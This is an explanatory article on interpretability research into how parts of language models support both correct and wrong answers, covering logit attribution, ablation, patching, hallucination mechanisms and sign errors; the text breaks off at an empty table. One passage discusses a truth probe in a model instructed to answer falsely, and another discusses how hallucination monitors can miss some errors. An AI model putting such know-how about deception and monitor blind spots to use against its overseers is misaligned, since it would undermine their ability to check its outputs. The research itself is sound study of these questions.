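# Model components that support both correct and incorrect answers

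## What does it mean for part of a model to help or hurt an answer?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Researchers often take a behaviour, such as naming the city a landmark is in, and try to find which parts of the network produce it. Several of these studies have found that the parts behind a model's correct answers are also involved in its errors, and sometimes push the model towards the wrong answer. This is a practical problem for AI safety because a number of proposed methods depend on finding the parts responsible for bad outputs and then removing, boosting or monitoring them.

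Words like "responsible" and "push" cover several different measurements, and the measurements can disagree.

### How the parts add up to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it scores every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next one. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that all operate on a shared set of vectors, one for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream, and later work has largely kept its account. The stream begins as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token at that position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer.

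An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, uses these weights to mix the contents of those positions, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream at the current position. One set of parameters determines which positions the head reads from and another determines what it copies, so a head can keep copying in the same way while its source changes. An MLP layer handles one position at a time. It maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and adds the result back to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes heads as mostly routing information and MLP layers as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

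"Component" here means any identifiable part of a model, large or small. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with at most a few billion parameters. These models contain only 234 to 1,188 components if each attention head and each MLP layer counts as one.

Because every component adds its output to the same vector, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

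The model compares this final vector with a fixed direction for each token in the vocabulary by taking their dot product, which gives the token's score, or logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is 2 higher is about 7.4 times as probable.

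A natural measure of this is the answer margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", it might be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A positive margin means that the model favours the correct answer over that wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives they compare, partly because a change that raises both logits equally leaves the margin the same. They also warn that the margin can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, and that simply damaging a model that was confidently wrong will have this effect. It therefore helps to look at the two logits separately as well. The choice of wrong answer also matters, since a component might raise the logit of "Rome" relative to "Paris" but not relative to "Milan".

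Since the final vector is a sum, the margin is also a sum, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the whole vector. Projecting one component's output onto the difference between the two answers' directions gives the number of logits by which that output raises or lowers the margin. This number is the component's direct contribution, and the technique is called direct logit attribution. In the simplest sense, a component helps an answer if its direct contribution is positive and hurts it if negative.

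### A head that helps on average

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and each prompt states an answer before asking the question. The stated answer is correct in 90 prompts and incorrect in 10. One attention head adds 2 logits to whatever answer the prompt states. For the 10 prompts with an incorrect statement, the margin is the correct answer's logit minus the stated answer's logit.

| Prompts | Statement | Margin without the head | Head's contribution | Margin with the head |
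|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | true | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| 30 | true | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| 10 | false | +1 | −2 | −1 |

With the head in place, the model gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong. The head causes all 10 errors, because the rest of the model ranks the correct answer first on each of those questions. Removing the head corrects those 10 answers but makes 30 others wrong, so the model gets 70 right. Those 30 are collateral damage, meaning correct answers lost to an intervention meant to remove errors.

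The head's mean contribution is (90 × 2 − 10 × 2) / 100, or +1.6 logits. Someone who saw only that number would correctly call the head helpful on average, and might give it one of the role names collected in surveys such as *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), but wouldn't know that it causes every mistake the model makes. Someone who studied only the 10 errors would correctly find that the head contributes −2 logits each time and that removing it fixes every error.

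Averages hide this in real models too. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave Pythia models, a family of small open models, four labelled pairs of numbers and had them label a fifth according to the hidden rule. Among the heads that responded to the examples, one group supported the correct label and another opposed it. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the supporting group lowered the mean margin by 0.25 logits, removing the opposing group raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. On a second family of rules, removing both groups lowered the mean margin by 0.14 logits but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which side of zero each margin falls, so small shifts across zero can raise accuracy even when larger shifts elsewhere lower the mean. The models' initial accuracy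 was only 55 to 61 percent, where guessing gives about half, so many margins were probably near zero.

### What direct contribution leaves out

A direct contribution measures only a component's straight path to the output and leaves out its effects through later layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that a later head may amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote. If the later head cancels it, the earlier head's direct contribution can even have the opposite sign to its true effect. The paper also notes that the method misses any output that affects the answer only after a later MLP layer has transformed it.

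A related problem arises when some components erase what earlier ones wrote, apparently to free space in the residual stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) points out that the two components then show large contributions that mostly cancel. The erasing component would look like it hurts the answer, even though it only removes something that was never meant to reach the output.

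Negative contributions are also extremely common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split eighteen models into individual neurons and thin slices of attention heads, and added up everything that pushed away from the token the model was about to produce. The total was typically seven times the net push towards that token. Most of this negative push looked general-purpose, and Oskin searched for components dedicated to suppressing a particular rival token without finding any. A negative contribution alone is therefore weak evidence that a component is working against an answer.

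### Testing by intervention

The obvious way to test whether a component affects an answer is to ablate it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and rerunning the rest of the model. The replacement can be zeros (zero ablation) or the component's average output over many prompts (mean ablation). If the answer changes, it depended on the component, at least on that prompt.

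Ablation and direct contribution often give different estimates of the size of a component's effect. When Oskin removed the top contributors to a prediction, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of what their direct contributions implied, because the remaining components then computed something different, an effect called self-repair.

The replacement value can matter even more, and can determine whether a group of heads appears to help. Suppose all 100 prompts in the example had the same correct answer and the same wrong one. The head's average output would then carry a 1.6-logit boost for the correct answer. Mean ablation would give every prompt that boost, and the model would score 100, compared with 70 under zero ablation. If the answers varied from prompt to prompt, the boosts would largely cancel in the average and the two methods would roughly agree. The choice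 of replacement reversed the result in one of Wang's settings, where zeroing the heads that supported the correct label cut accuracy from 54.6 to 31.2 percent, while replacing their outputs with the average raised it to 63.4 percent.

Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of one component.
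2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's output with the saved one.
3. See whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

If it does, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names, since the two prompts differ only in that. For the same reason, the test cannot detect a component whose role is the same in both prompts, such as one that establishes that the answer should be a city.

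Copying a component's activity from a run that goes right into one that goes wrong tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the answer needs it. The two tests can easily give different results. If either of two heads can do a job, restoring one is enough, but breaking one changes nothing because the other still works. If the job takes both, the answer needs each head, but restoring only one doesn't help. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of metric and of contrasting prompt can also change the results.

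In the 100-question example, patching would find the head immediately. If we take the head's output from a prompt with the true statement and copy it into the same prompt with a false statement, the margin rises from −1 to +3. This shows that the head carries the stated answer. Whether the head helps the model overall depends on how often the statements are true, which patching doesn't measure.

Steering changes the residual stream directly, rather than changing a component. The experimenter adds or subtracts a direction and observes how the behaviour changes. Success shows that the direction is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it, or on it alone. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, where a single direction can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, although other structures may matter too. Applying the same steering to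 every prompt can also fix some answers while breaking others. A push of 2 logits against the stated answer in all 100 prompts would have exactly the same effect as removing the head, fixing 10 answers and breaking 30.

### Probes, features and circuits

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations (the numbers its components produce on a given input). An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 74 percent of the trials where the model had produced the wrong one. A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories may instead be detecting which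 word is present, since the two go together.

How well a probe can decode information from an activation does not always match how much that activation affects the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches of both kinds in image models that count objects. In late layers, a probe can decode the count well from activations that no longer affect the answer. In middle layers, patching some activations changes the answer even though a probe can decode little about the count from them.

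A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers study features as well as heads and neurons. Features are directions in a model's activations that stand for something recognisable. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this set is usually 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream. It also cautions that, for any kind of component, strong activation does not prove that the model needed it, since a later layer may cancel its effect. Because the autoencoder only approximates the activations, its features can miss some of what the model computes.

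A circuit is a set of components, with their connections, that accounts for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues list three tests for a circuit: removing it should destroy the behaviour (necessity), keeping it and disabling the rest should preserve the behaviour (sufficiency), and removing it should leave other behaviours mostly unchanged (specificity). A circuit that passes the first two tests may not be the only one that does. Oskin searched for small sufficient sets from two different starting points, and in about a fifth of cases the two sets shared no components. Li and Subramani found that the circuits two automated methods produced for the same task overlapped less than the circuits one of those methods produced for two different tasks. Whether a study finds that a head is "in the circuit" for errors may therefore depend on the method it used.

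### Four kinds of shared involvement

A study may find that the same component is involved in both a model's correct answers and its errors. At least four different situations fit that description, and they call for different responses.

The component may be doing its usual job on bad input. The head in the example is a pure case because it always adds 2 logits to the stated answer, whether or not the statement in the prompt is true. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes something close to this in a model instructed not to use a certain word. The late MLP layers pushed towards that word with or without the instruction, both when the model obeyed and when it used the word anyway. The two outcomes differed partly in how strongly the layers pushed. A researcher can test for this by measuring the component's effect on the stated or expected answer, rather than on the correct one, and checking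 whether it stays the same.

Alternatively, the effect itself may change sign with the context, which is called role reversal. Wang's opposing heads may be an example. In the smallest model, removing one group of them raised the margin of the correct label on the number rules, but lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56 when the task was to supply antonyms. Role reversal and doing the usual job on bad input are both forms of recruitment, the general term for a component that supports correct answers on some inputs and a wrong answer on others. The line between the two forms depends on how one describes the component's job. A head that always suppresses whatever earlier layers favour too strongly would appear to reverse roles if one tracked only the correct answer, but would appear consistent if one tracked the favoured answer. A claim of role reversal is therefore weak unless someone has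 looked carefully for a description under which the component does the same thing in both contexts.

A third possibility is that the model uses the component in both cases but the component writes different content. An MLP layer that supplies "Rome" for the Colosseum may supply "Milan" for some lesser-known building in Rome. The neurons active inside the layer may be quite different in the two cases, so there need not be a single effect that helps one answer and hurts the other. This is likely when components are large. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks (5.4 points with their second method). The circuits of unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. When they built circuits from individual neurons instead, removing a task's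 own circuit hurt that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. We should therefore more or less expect correct and incorrect answers to pass through the same layer, and we learn little from finding that they do until we look inside it.

Finally, the component may be active during the error without causing it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a truth probe in a model instructed to answer true-or-false statements falsely. They broke the probe down into sparse-autoencoder features and removed different sets of them. Removing features that had large weights in the probe and to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped the answer on up to 27 percent of statements. Removing features that only had large weights in the probe flipped 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for randomly chosen features. Since those features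 still had a small effect, the distinction between being active during an error and causing it is a matter of degree. Removing the influential features also didn't make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, regardless of which answer was correct. A feature can therefore affect false answers without being what makes them false.

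## Are false facts recalled by the same route as true ones?

Researchers usually call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. Some hallucinations are guesses about subjects the model has hardly any information on. Others come from associations the model learned, such as a link between two names that often appear together. These seem to pass through much the same layers and positions as correct answers, while guesses about unfamiliar subjects look different inside the model.

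### The three-step account of recall

The standard account of correct recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which should lead to "Apple". The account has three steps:

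1. Early layers, mainly MLP layers, enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt.
3. In upper layers, the last position uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector, usually through attention heads.

To test this, Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject across a band of layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. They also read the subject's vector as if it were a prediction, and by the upper layers close to half of its top 50 tokens were related to the subject. For the American footballer Joe Montana, these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The vector therefore holds many attributes, so the extraction step could pick a wrong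 one. They saw attention heads do the extraction in about 70 percent of predictions, so even correct recall doesn't always follow the account.

Later papers often give a slightly different account, in which early layers enrich the subject, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last position, and upper layers extract the attribute there. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more in Qwen models.

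### Two kinds of false answer

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, applied this account to errors. They tested two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 12,293 prompts, each for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA completed 3,506 of them correctly and Mistral 3,354.

They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the person named in the prompt. For each prompt, they blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The cut-off was the average change for correct answers. Wrong answers above it were classed as associated hallucinations, and the rest as unassociated hallucinations. LLaMA produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations,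 so about one in six of its errors was associated, compared with about one in seven for Mistral.

The paper uses Barack Obama as an example, although its test prompts didn't ask about cities. His name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association gives the correct answer for where he taught law but a false one for where he was born, which is Honolulu. (The paper's example of a true statement is that he studied in Chicago, which is wrong.) By contrast, a model with no information about a "Brenda Johnston" might give Portland as her birthplace, a plausible city with no particular connection to her.

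After sorting the errors, Cheang and colleagues intervened on LLaMA layer by layer. They corrupted the subject's vectors, blocked attention from the last position to the subject, and corrupted the vector at the last position. In each test, the layers that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated hallucinations. The effects on unassociated hallucinations were much weaker.

Unassociated hallucinations also differed from the other two groups without any intervention. In the middle layers, their subject vectors were about 5 percent shorter than those for correct answers, while those for associated hallucinations were about the same length as for correct answers. At layer 25, the last-position vectors of unassociated hallucinations still resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 within each of the other two groups. The model's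 state before an unassociated answer apparently depends more on the wording of the question and less on the person. Five in six of LLaMA's errors were unassociated, so the evidence that associated hallucinations take the same route as correct answers does not extend to factual errors in general.

### How much the sorting step builds in

Cheang and colleagues defined associated hallucinations as errors that change a lot when the model can't attend to the subject, so it is circular to find that blocking this attention changes them a lot. They acknowledge this, and treat the other two interventions, on the subject's vectors and on the last position, as independent validation.

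The test on the subject's vectors seems only partly independent of the sorting step. If an answer depends on what attention reads from the subject, corrupting those vectors should change it too, though the test does add some information about which layers matter. Corrupting the last position is less closely tied to the sorting step, but all three interventions use the same measure, which could produce some of the agreement. Correct answers and associated hallucinations both concentrate probability on a few tokens, while unassociated hallucinations spread it over many. A concentrated distribution may have more room to change when disrupted.

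Better evidence comes from Wikipedia page views, which Cheang and colleagues used to estimate how popular each person was. Among the least popular people, 5 percent of answers were correct, 1 percent were associated hallucinations and 94 percent were unassociated. Among the most popular, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 percent. The sorting step did not use page views, yet associated hallucinations appeared mostly where correct recall did. This also suggests that associated hallucinations are not mainly guesses based on surnames. A surname alone narrows down what someone's father is likely to be called, so an answer can depend on a name without any stored facts about the person. But obscure people have surnames too, so if this were the main explanation, associated hallucinations should have been common among them.

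The cut-off also applies only to wrong answers. A wrong answer had to move more than average to count as associated, while correct answers that moved less than average stayed in the correct group. Some "unassociated" errors may therefore depend on the subject about as much as many correct answers do. Matching correct and wrong answers on how far they moved would make the comparison cleaner.

Even taken at face value, the interventions show only that true and false facts are recalled through the same layers and positions. They don't show whether the same heads extract true and false attributes.

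### Detecting false answers and training models to refuse

If internal states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something, a detector that reads those states should catch unassociated hallucinations and miss associated ones. Cheang and colleagues tested five detectors on LLaMA, training and testing them separately on each kind of error. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5.

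| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Last position's vector | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The attention detector does well on unassociated errors partly because the sorting step selected errors that depend weakly on the subject. The detector that uses answer probability is more informative, because its score of 0.49 means LLaMA was about as confident in associated hallucinations as in correct answers. But 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, so the last position carries some information that separates true recall from false. Mixing both kinds of error gives an AUROC of about 0.8, which hides how poorly the detector does on the associated ones. A monitor built on neurons linked to hallucination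 could have the same weakness if those neurons mainly respond to a lack of recall.

Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to refuse, fine-tuning it on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new prompts, it refused 82 percent of those where it would have given an unassociated hallucination, 28 percent of those where it would have given an associated one, and 29.5 percent of those it would have answered correctly. The training therefore did not make LLaMA refuse associated hallucinations more often than correct answers.

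Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the model's refusal rate on them to only 33 percent, and its rate on unassociated ones was just 23.5 percent. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the vectors behind associated hallucinations, which leaves the model no common pattern to learn. Heavier training might work better, since they made only one pass through 2,000 examples and trained small adapters rather than the whole model.

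### Other ways to divide the errors

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, had earlier classified errors by reading the output of each MLP layer at the subject as if it were a prediction, rather than by blocking attention. They checked whether the correct answer ever ranked in the top 1 percent of the vocabulary. If it never did, they called the error an enrichment failure, because the early layers hadn't supplied the fact. Otherwise they called it an extraction failure. In extraction failures, the early and middle layers supplied plenty of information about the correct answer, as they do in correct recall, but the subject often had a stronger link to the wrong answer. This is close to the Obama example and gives partly independent support for the idea that some errors share the early part of the route with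 correct recall.

The proportions differ widely, though. Extraction failures made up 78 percent of Llama-2's errors, 70 percent of Pythia's and 33 percent of GPT-J's, but only 16 percent of LLaMA-3's errors in the later study were associated. Extraction failures and associated errors are different categories, since an answer can depend heavily on the subject even if the correct answer was never available. The top 1 percent is also a lenient standard, covering 320 tokens in Llama-2, and the studies used different questions. The share of errors that take the recall route depends on the model, the questions and the definition.

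Some evidence suggests that false facts are recalled differently. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat for the same fact in several wordings and kept cases where it answered some correctly and others incorrectly. The model must have stored these facts, yet its internal processing still differed when it answered incorrectly. The probability of a correct answer typically rose steeply around layer 20 of 32, whereas a wrong answer was often already present with low probability in the early layers and never made this jump. In the wrong cases, late MLP layers pushed the correct answer down and the wrong one up. A classifier trained on these layer-by-layer curves separated correct from incorrect outputs with 88 percent accuracy.

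This accuracy is much higher than the results on associated hallucinations would suggest, but the errors were mixed. In a sample of about 200, nearly half were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text rather than wrong names. For example, when asked for the professional field of the mathematician Isaac Barrow, the model replied that it was not clear from the information provided. That reply doesn't recall a false fact, and it should be fairly easy to tell apart from an answer like "mathematics". Jiang and colleagues report a single accuracy for all types of error, so the accuracy for confident wrong names could be lower. Their results do show that a model can have a fact stored and still fail to recall it when the wording changes.

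### Declining by default

In most of these tests, LLaMA and Mistral were completing sentences, so they had little opportunity to decline to answer. Developers train chat models to decline when they lack the information, so a further question is why these models sometimes give a false answer instead.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximation of the model that is easier to interpret, used it to trace which features influenced an output, and tested the resulting hypotheses by changing those features in the original model.

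When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features that are active on any chat-formatted prompt switched that group on, so declining seems to be the default. When asked about Michael Jordan instead, Claude answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features.

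Claude can fabricate an answer when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not available. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than in that prompt. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Claude declined, and none of the known-answer features were active.

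Interventions supported most of this account:

- Boosting the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Boosting them on the Batson prompt made it invent an answer.
- Inhibiting the features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" in place of a sport.
- Strongly inhibiting them on the Karpathy prompt eventually made Claude decline.

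For both Jordan and Karpathy, the recognition features appear to suppress the model's default of declining when a name is familiar. This helps with Jordan but leads to a false answer about Karpathy, because a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has the particular fact. It would also explain why a chat model might give false answers about popular people instead of declining, although neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Cheang and colleagues tested that connection.

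The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and the tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic tried. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make Claude decline, although the account suggests it should. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' usual activity to have interesting effects, which Lindsey and colleagues take to mean that they found only part of the mechanism.

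### Do other models work this way?

Lindsey and colleagues partly corroborated earlier work on open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that respond either to known or to unknown players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often.

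They also found that Gemma's extraction heads attended more to the names of known entities than unknown ones, and that adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention, even for known names. Recognition may therefore affect both whether the model answers and how much it can extract about the subject. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also found directions tied to inventing facts about unknown entities, and steering with them changed models' behaviour.

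Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether Gemma 2 2B relies on the two published features or merely responds to steering with them. Strong steering raised the share of declined answers about unknown entities from 33 to 79 percent. But when they set the unknown-entity feature to a high value within its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, an increase indistinguishable from zero. They then swapped each feature's values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Copying the unknown-entity feature's values from the unknown questions into the known ones reproduced only 12 percent of the natural difference in how often the model declined. Doing the same with the known-entity feature reproduced 5 percent, and neither effect was clearly different from zero.

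Another of their tests bears more directly on recall. Gemma's accuracy on questions about an entity was 11.2 percentage points higher when the prompt used the entity's common name rather than a rare alias. Copying the entire vector at the name from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. So the vector at the name affects accuracy, but the known-entity feature alone doesn't explain the gain.

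A broader direction, taken from the average difference between known and unknown entities, did more. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its natural values into questions about known entities reproduced 89 percent of the difference in declining, but removing those values from questions about unknown entities eliminated only 7 percent. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27 percent and removal eliminated 61 percent. We would expect Llama's result if other parts of the model carry the same information. These results don't directly contradict the Claude findings, since Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features rather than one, but they make the need for very strong interventions more worrying.

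Other replications have found that recognition is easier to detect than to control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) perfectly separated invented entities from real ones in Gemma 2 2B from layer 5 onwards. But when they added the direction that separated the two groups' activations, the model fabricated more. Across four models, a detection direction they built from output words was nearly perpendicular to the direction that promoted refusal.

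Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar recognition feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and newer model. The feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it didn't make the model better at choosing when to decline. Removing 200 features together raised wrong answers on questions about known entities from 62 to 77 percent and reduced correct answers from 8 percent to none.

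## Are wrong steps in a calculation written by the same layers as right ones?

Calculations allow a cleaner comparison of right and wrong answers than facts do. A false fact can differ from a true one in many ways, but a model sometimes gets every number in a calculation right and writes one wrong sign. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, collected about 1,500 of these errors from five open models, along with about 1,700 correct signs from similar places. They found that the same late MLP layers write both the wrong and the right signs, and that an intervention that fixes wrong signs usually breaks right ones too.

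### One wrong sign

In the first task, the models computed determinants of 4×4 matrices. A determinant is a single number calculated from a matrix, and the standard method breaks it into four terms with alternating signs, starting with a plus. On one problem, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus before the third term, where the method requires a plus. This turned −120 into +120, so the model answered 323 instead of 83. The rest of its arithmetic was correct.

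The second task was integration by parts, a calculus method based on the rule ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du. Applying the rule more than once puts one subtraction inside another. A typical error is to expand −2(xeˣ − eˣ) as −2xeˣ − 2eˣ instead of −2xeˣ + 2eˣ.

The other four models were Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Phi-4 (14B). Stronger models may not make these mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no sign errors on the benchmark that supplied the first determinant problems.

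Agarwal and colleagues kept an error only if the number was right but the sign was wrong. Together with the correct signs, this gave 3,253 cases. They used 1,000 of these (the discovery set) to choose which layers to study and kept the other 2,253 (the held-out set) for testing. They preregistered the tests, recording their predictions and pass marks before measuring anything on the held-out cases. Of 29 predictions, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one failed.

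Two of their results are weaker evidence than the rest. They added the Llama steering test on determinants later and label it exploratory. For Gemma, they preregistered layers 55 and 58 but mostly report layers 58 and 60, which looked stronger in the held-out data.

### Where the model settles on a sign

The researchers replayed each solution up to the token just before the sign and measured the sign lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. The sign lead equals the answer margin if the written sign is correct, and the answer margin multiplied by −1 if it is wrong.

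They read the residual stream at each layer as if it were the final one, and looked for the layer where the lead was largest. For wrong signs, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 72 to 97 percent of cases on determinants and 70 to 100 percent on integration by parts, depending on the model. Correct signs also peaked late, except in Gemma on determinants, where only 36 percent did. Gemma's early layers apparently copied minus signs from the text it had just written. These percentages exclude cases where the final lead was under 2 logits, including about a third of the wrong signs on determinants.

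The MLP layers with the largest direct contributions were also the same for right and wrong signs. In Llama, which has 80 layers numbered from 0, they were layers 77 and 79. Agarwal and colleagues tested five later layers by removing the part of their output that favours one sign over the other. On determinants, this lowered Llama's lead by 4.3 logits for wrong signs and 6.9 for right ones. Doing the same to random sets of five layers lowered it by less than 1 logit on average.

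MLP layers are so large that finding that the same ones write both right and wrong signs is weak evidence on its own. A more informative test compares what a layer does when the model writes a plus and when it writes a minus.

### Stamps, amplifiers and a rescue layer

Some layers, which Agarwal and colleagues call stamps, push towards minus regardless of which sign the model writes. Other layers, which they call amplifiers, push towards whichever sign the model is about to write. Both push towards minus when the model writes a minus, so telling them apart requires cases where it writes a plus.

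The table gives the direct contribution, in logits, of one late layer in each model to the sign the model wrote on determinants. A negative number means the layer pushed towards the other sign.

| Layer | Wrong plus | Right plus | Wrong minus | Right minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | −0.72 | −1.02 | +1.74 | +1.72 |
| Llama, layer 79 | +2.99 | +3.38 | +1.13 | +2.76 |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | +1.56 | +2.12 | +0.97 | +0.96 |
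| Gemma, layer 58 | −0.98 | +2.30 | +2.18 | +4.56 |
| Mistral, layer 39 | −0.14 | +0.99 | +0.18 | +0.93 |

Qwen's layer 75 pushed towards minus even when Qwen wrote a plus. Llama's layer 79 and Phi-4's layer 39 amplified whichever sign the model wrote. Mistral's layer weakly amplified right signs and had little effect on wrong ones.

Both types are examples of recruitment rather than role reversal, because each does the same job whether the answer is right or wrong. A stamp helps when the correct sign is minus and hurts when it is plus, while an amplifier helps when the model is about to be right and hurts when it is about to be wrong.

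Gemma's layer 58 is harder to classify, since it opposed wrong pluses and supported right ones. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as a stamp on errors and an amplifier on correct answers. The numbers also fit a layer that adds two pushes at once, a fixed one towards minus and another towards the written sign. On determinants, these pushes are about 1.6 and 0.6 logits for wrong signs, and about 1.1 and 3.4 for right signs. On integration by parts, where the layer supported wrong pluses too, they are 1.4 and 2.1 for wrong signs, and 1.0 and 3.9 for right ones. The fixed push hardly changes across the four groups, so the layer may keep the same role throughout and follow the rest of the model more closely when the model is right.

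Qwen also has a layer that opposes its stamps. Layer 77, between the two stamp layers (75 and 78), opposes them most strongly when Qwen writes a plus. Agarwal and colleagues call it a rescue layer, and suggest that Qwen writes a wrong minus when nothing opposes the stamps. That name may not fit, because the layer presumably also supported Qwen's wrong pluses on determinants. Qwen wrote 104 of those, slightly more than its 102 wrong minuses. On integration by parts, Qwen wrote a minus in all 111 cases, and the opposing push did not appear.

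No model had a main sign-writing layer that always pushed towards plus, and the models wrote about twice as many wrong minuses as wrong pluses (1,037 against 491). This may be because people write the sign of a negative result, as in "−67", but rarely write "+67". In a small test on short arithmetic problems, Qwen's layer 78 was already a stamp before the model was trained to follow instructions. Layer 75 supported pluses at that stage, so later training seems to have changed its role.

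### Steering the sign

For the steering test, Agarwal and colleagues used the direction that raises the logit of minus and lowers the logit of plus. At two late layers in each model, they measured the component of the layer's output along this direction and subtracted three times that component. Subtracting it once would remove the layer's push towards either sign, so subtracting it three times reverses the push and doubles its size.

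These are the results on determinants. "Flipped" means that a wrong sign changed, and "broken" means that a right one did.

| Model | Wrong minus flipped | Right minus broken | Wrong plus flipped | Right plus broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
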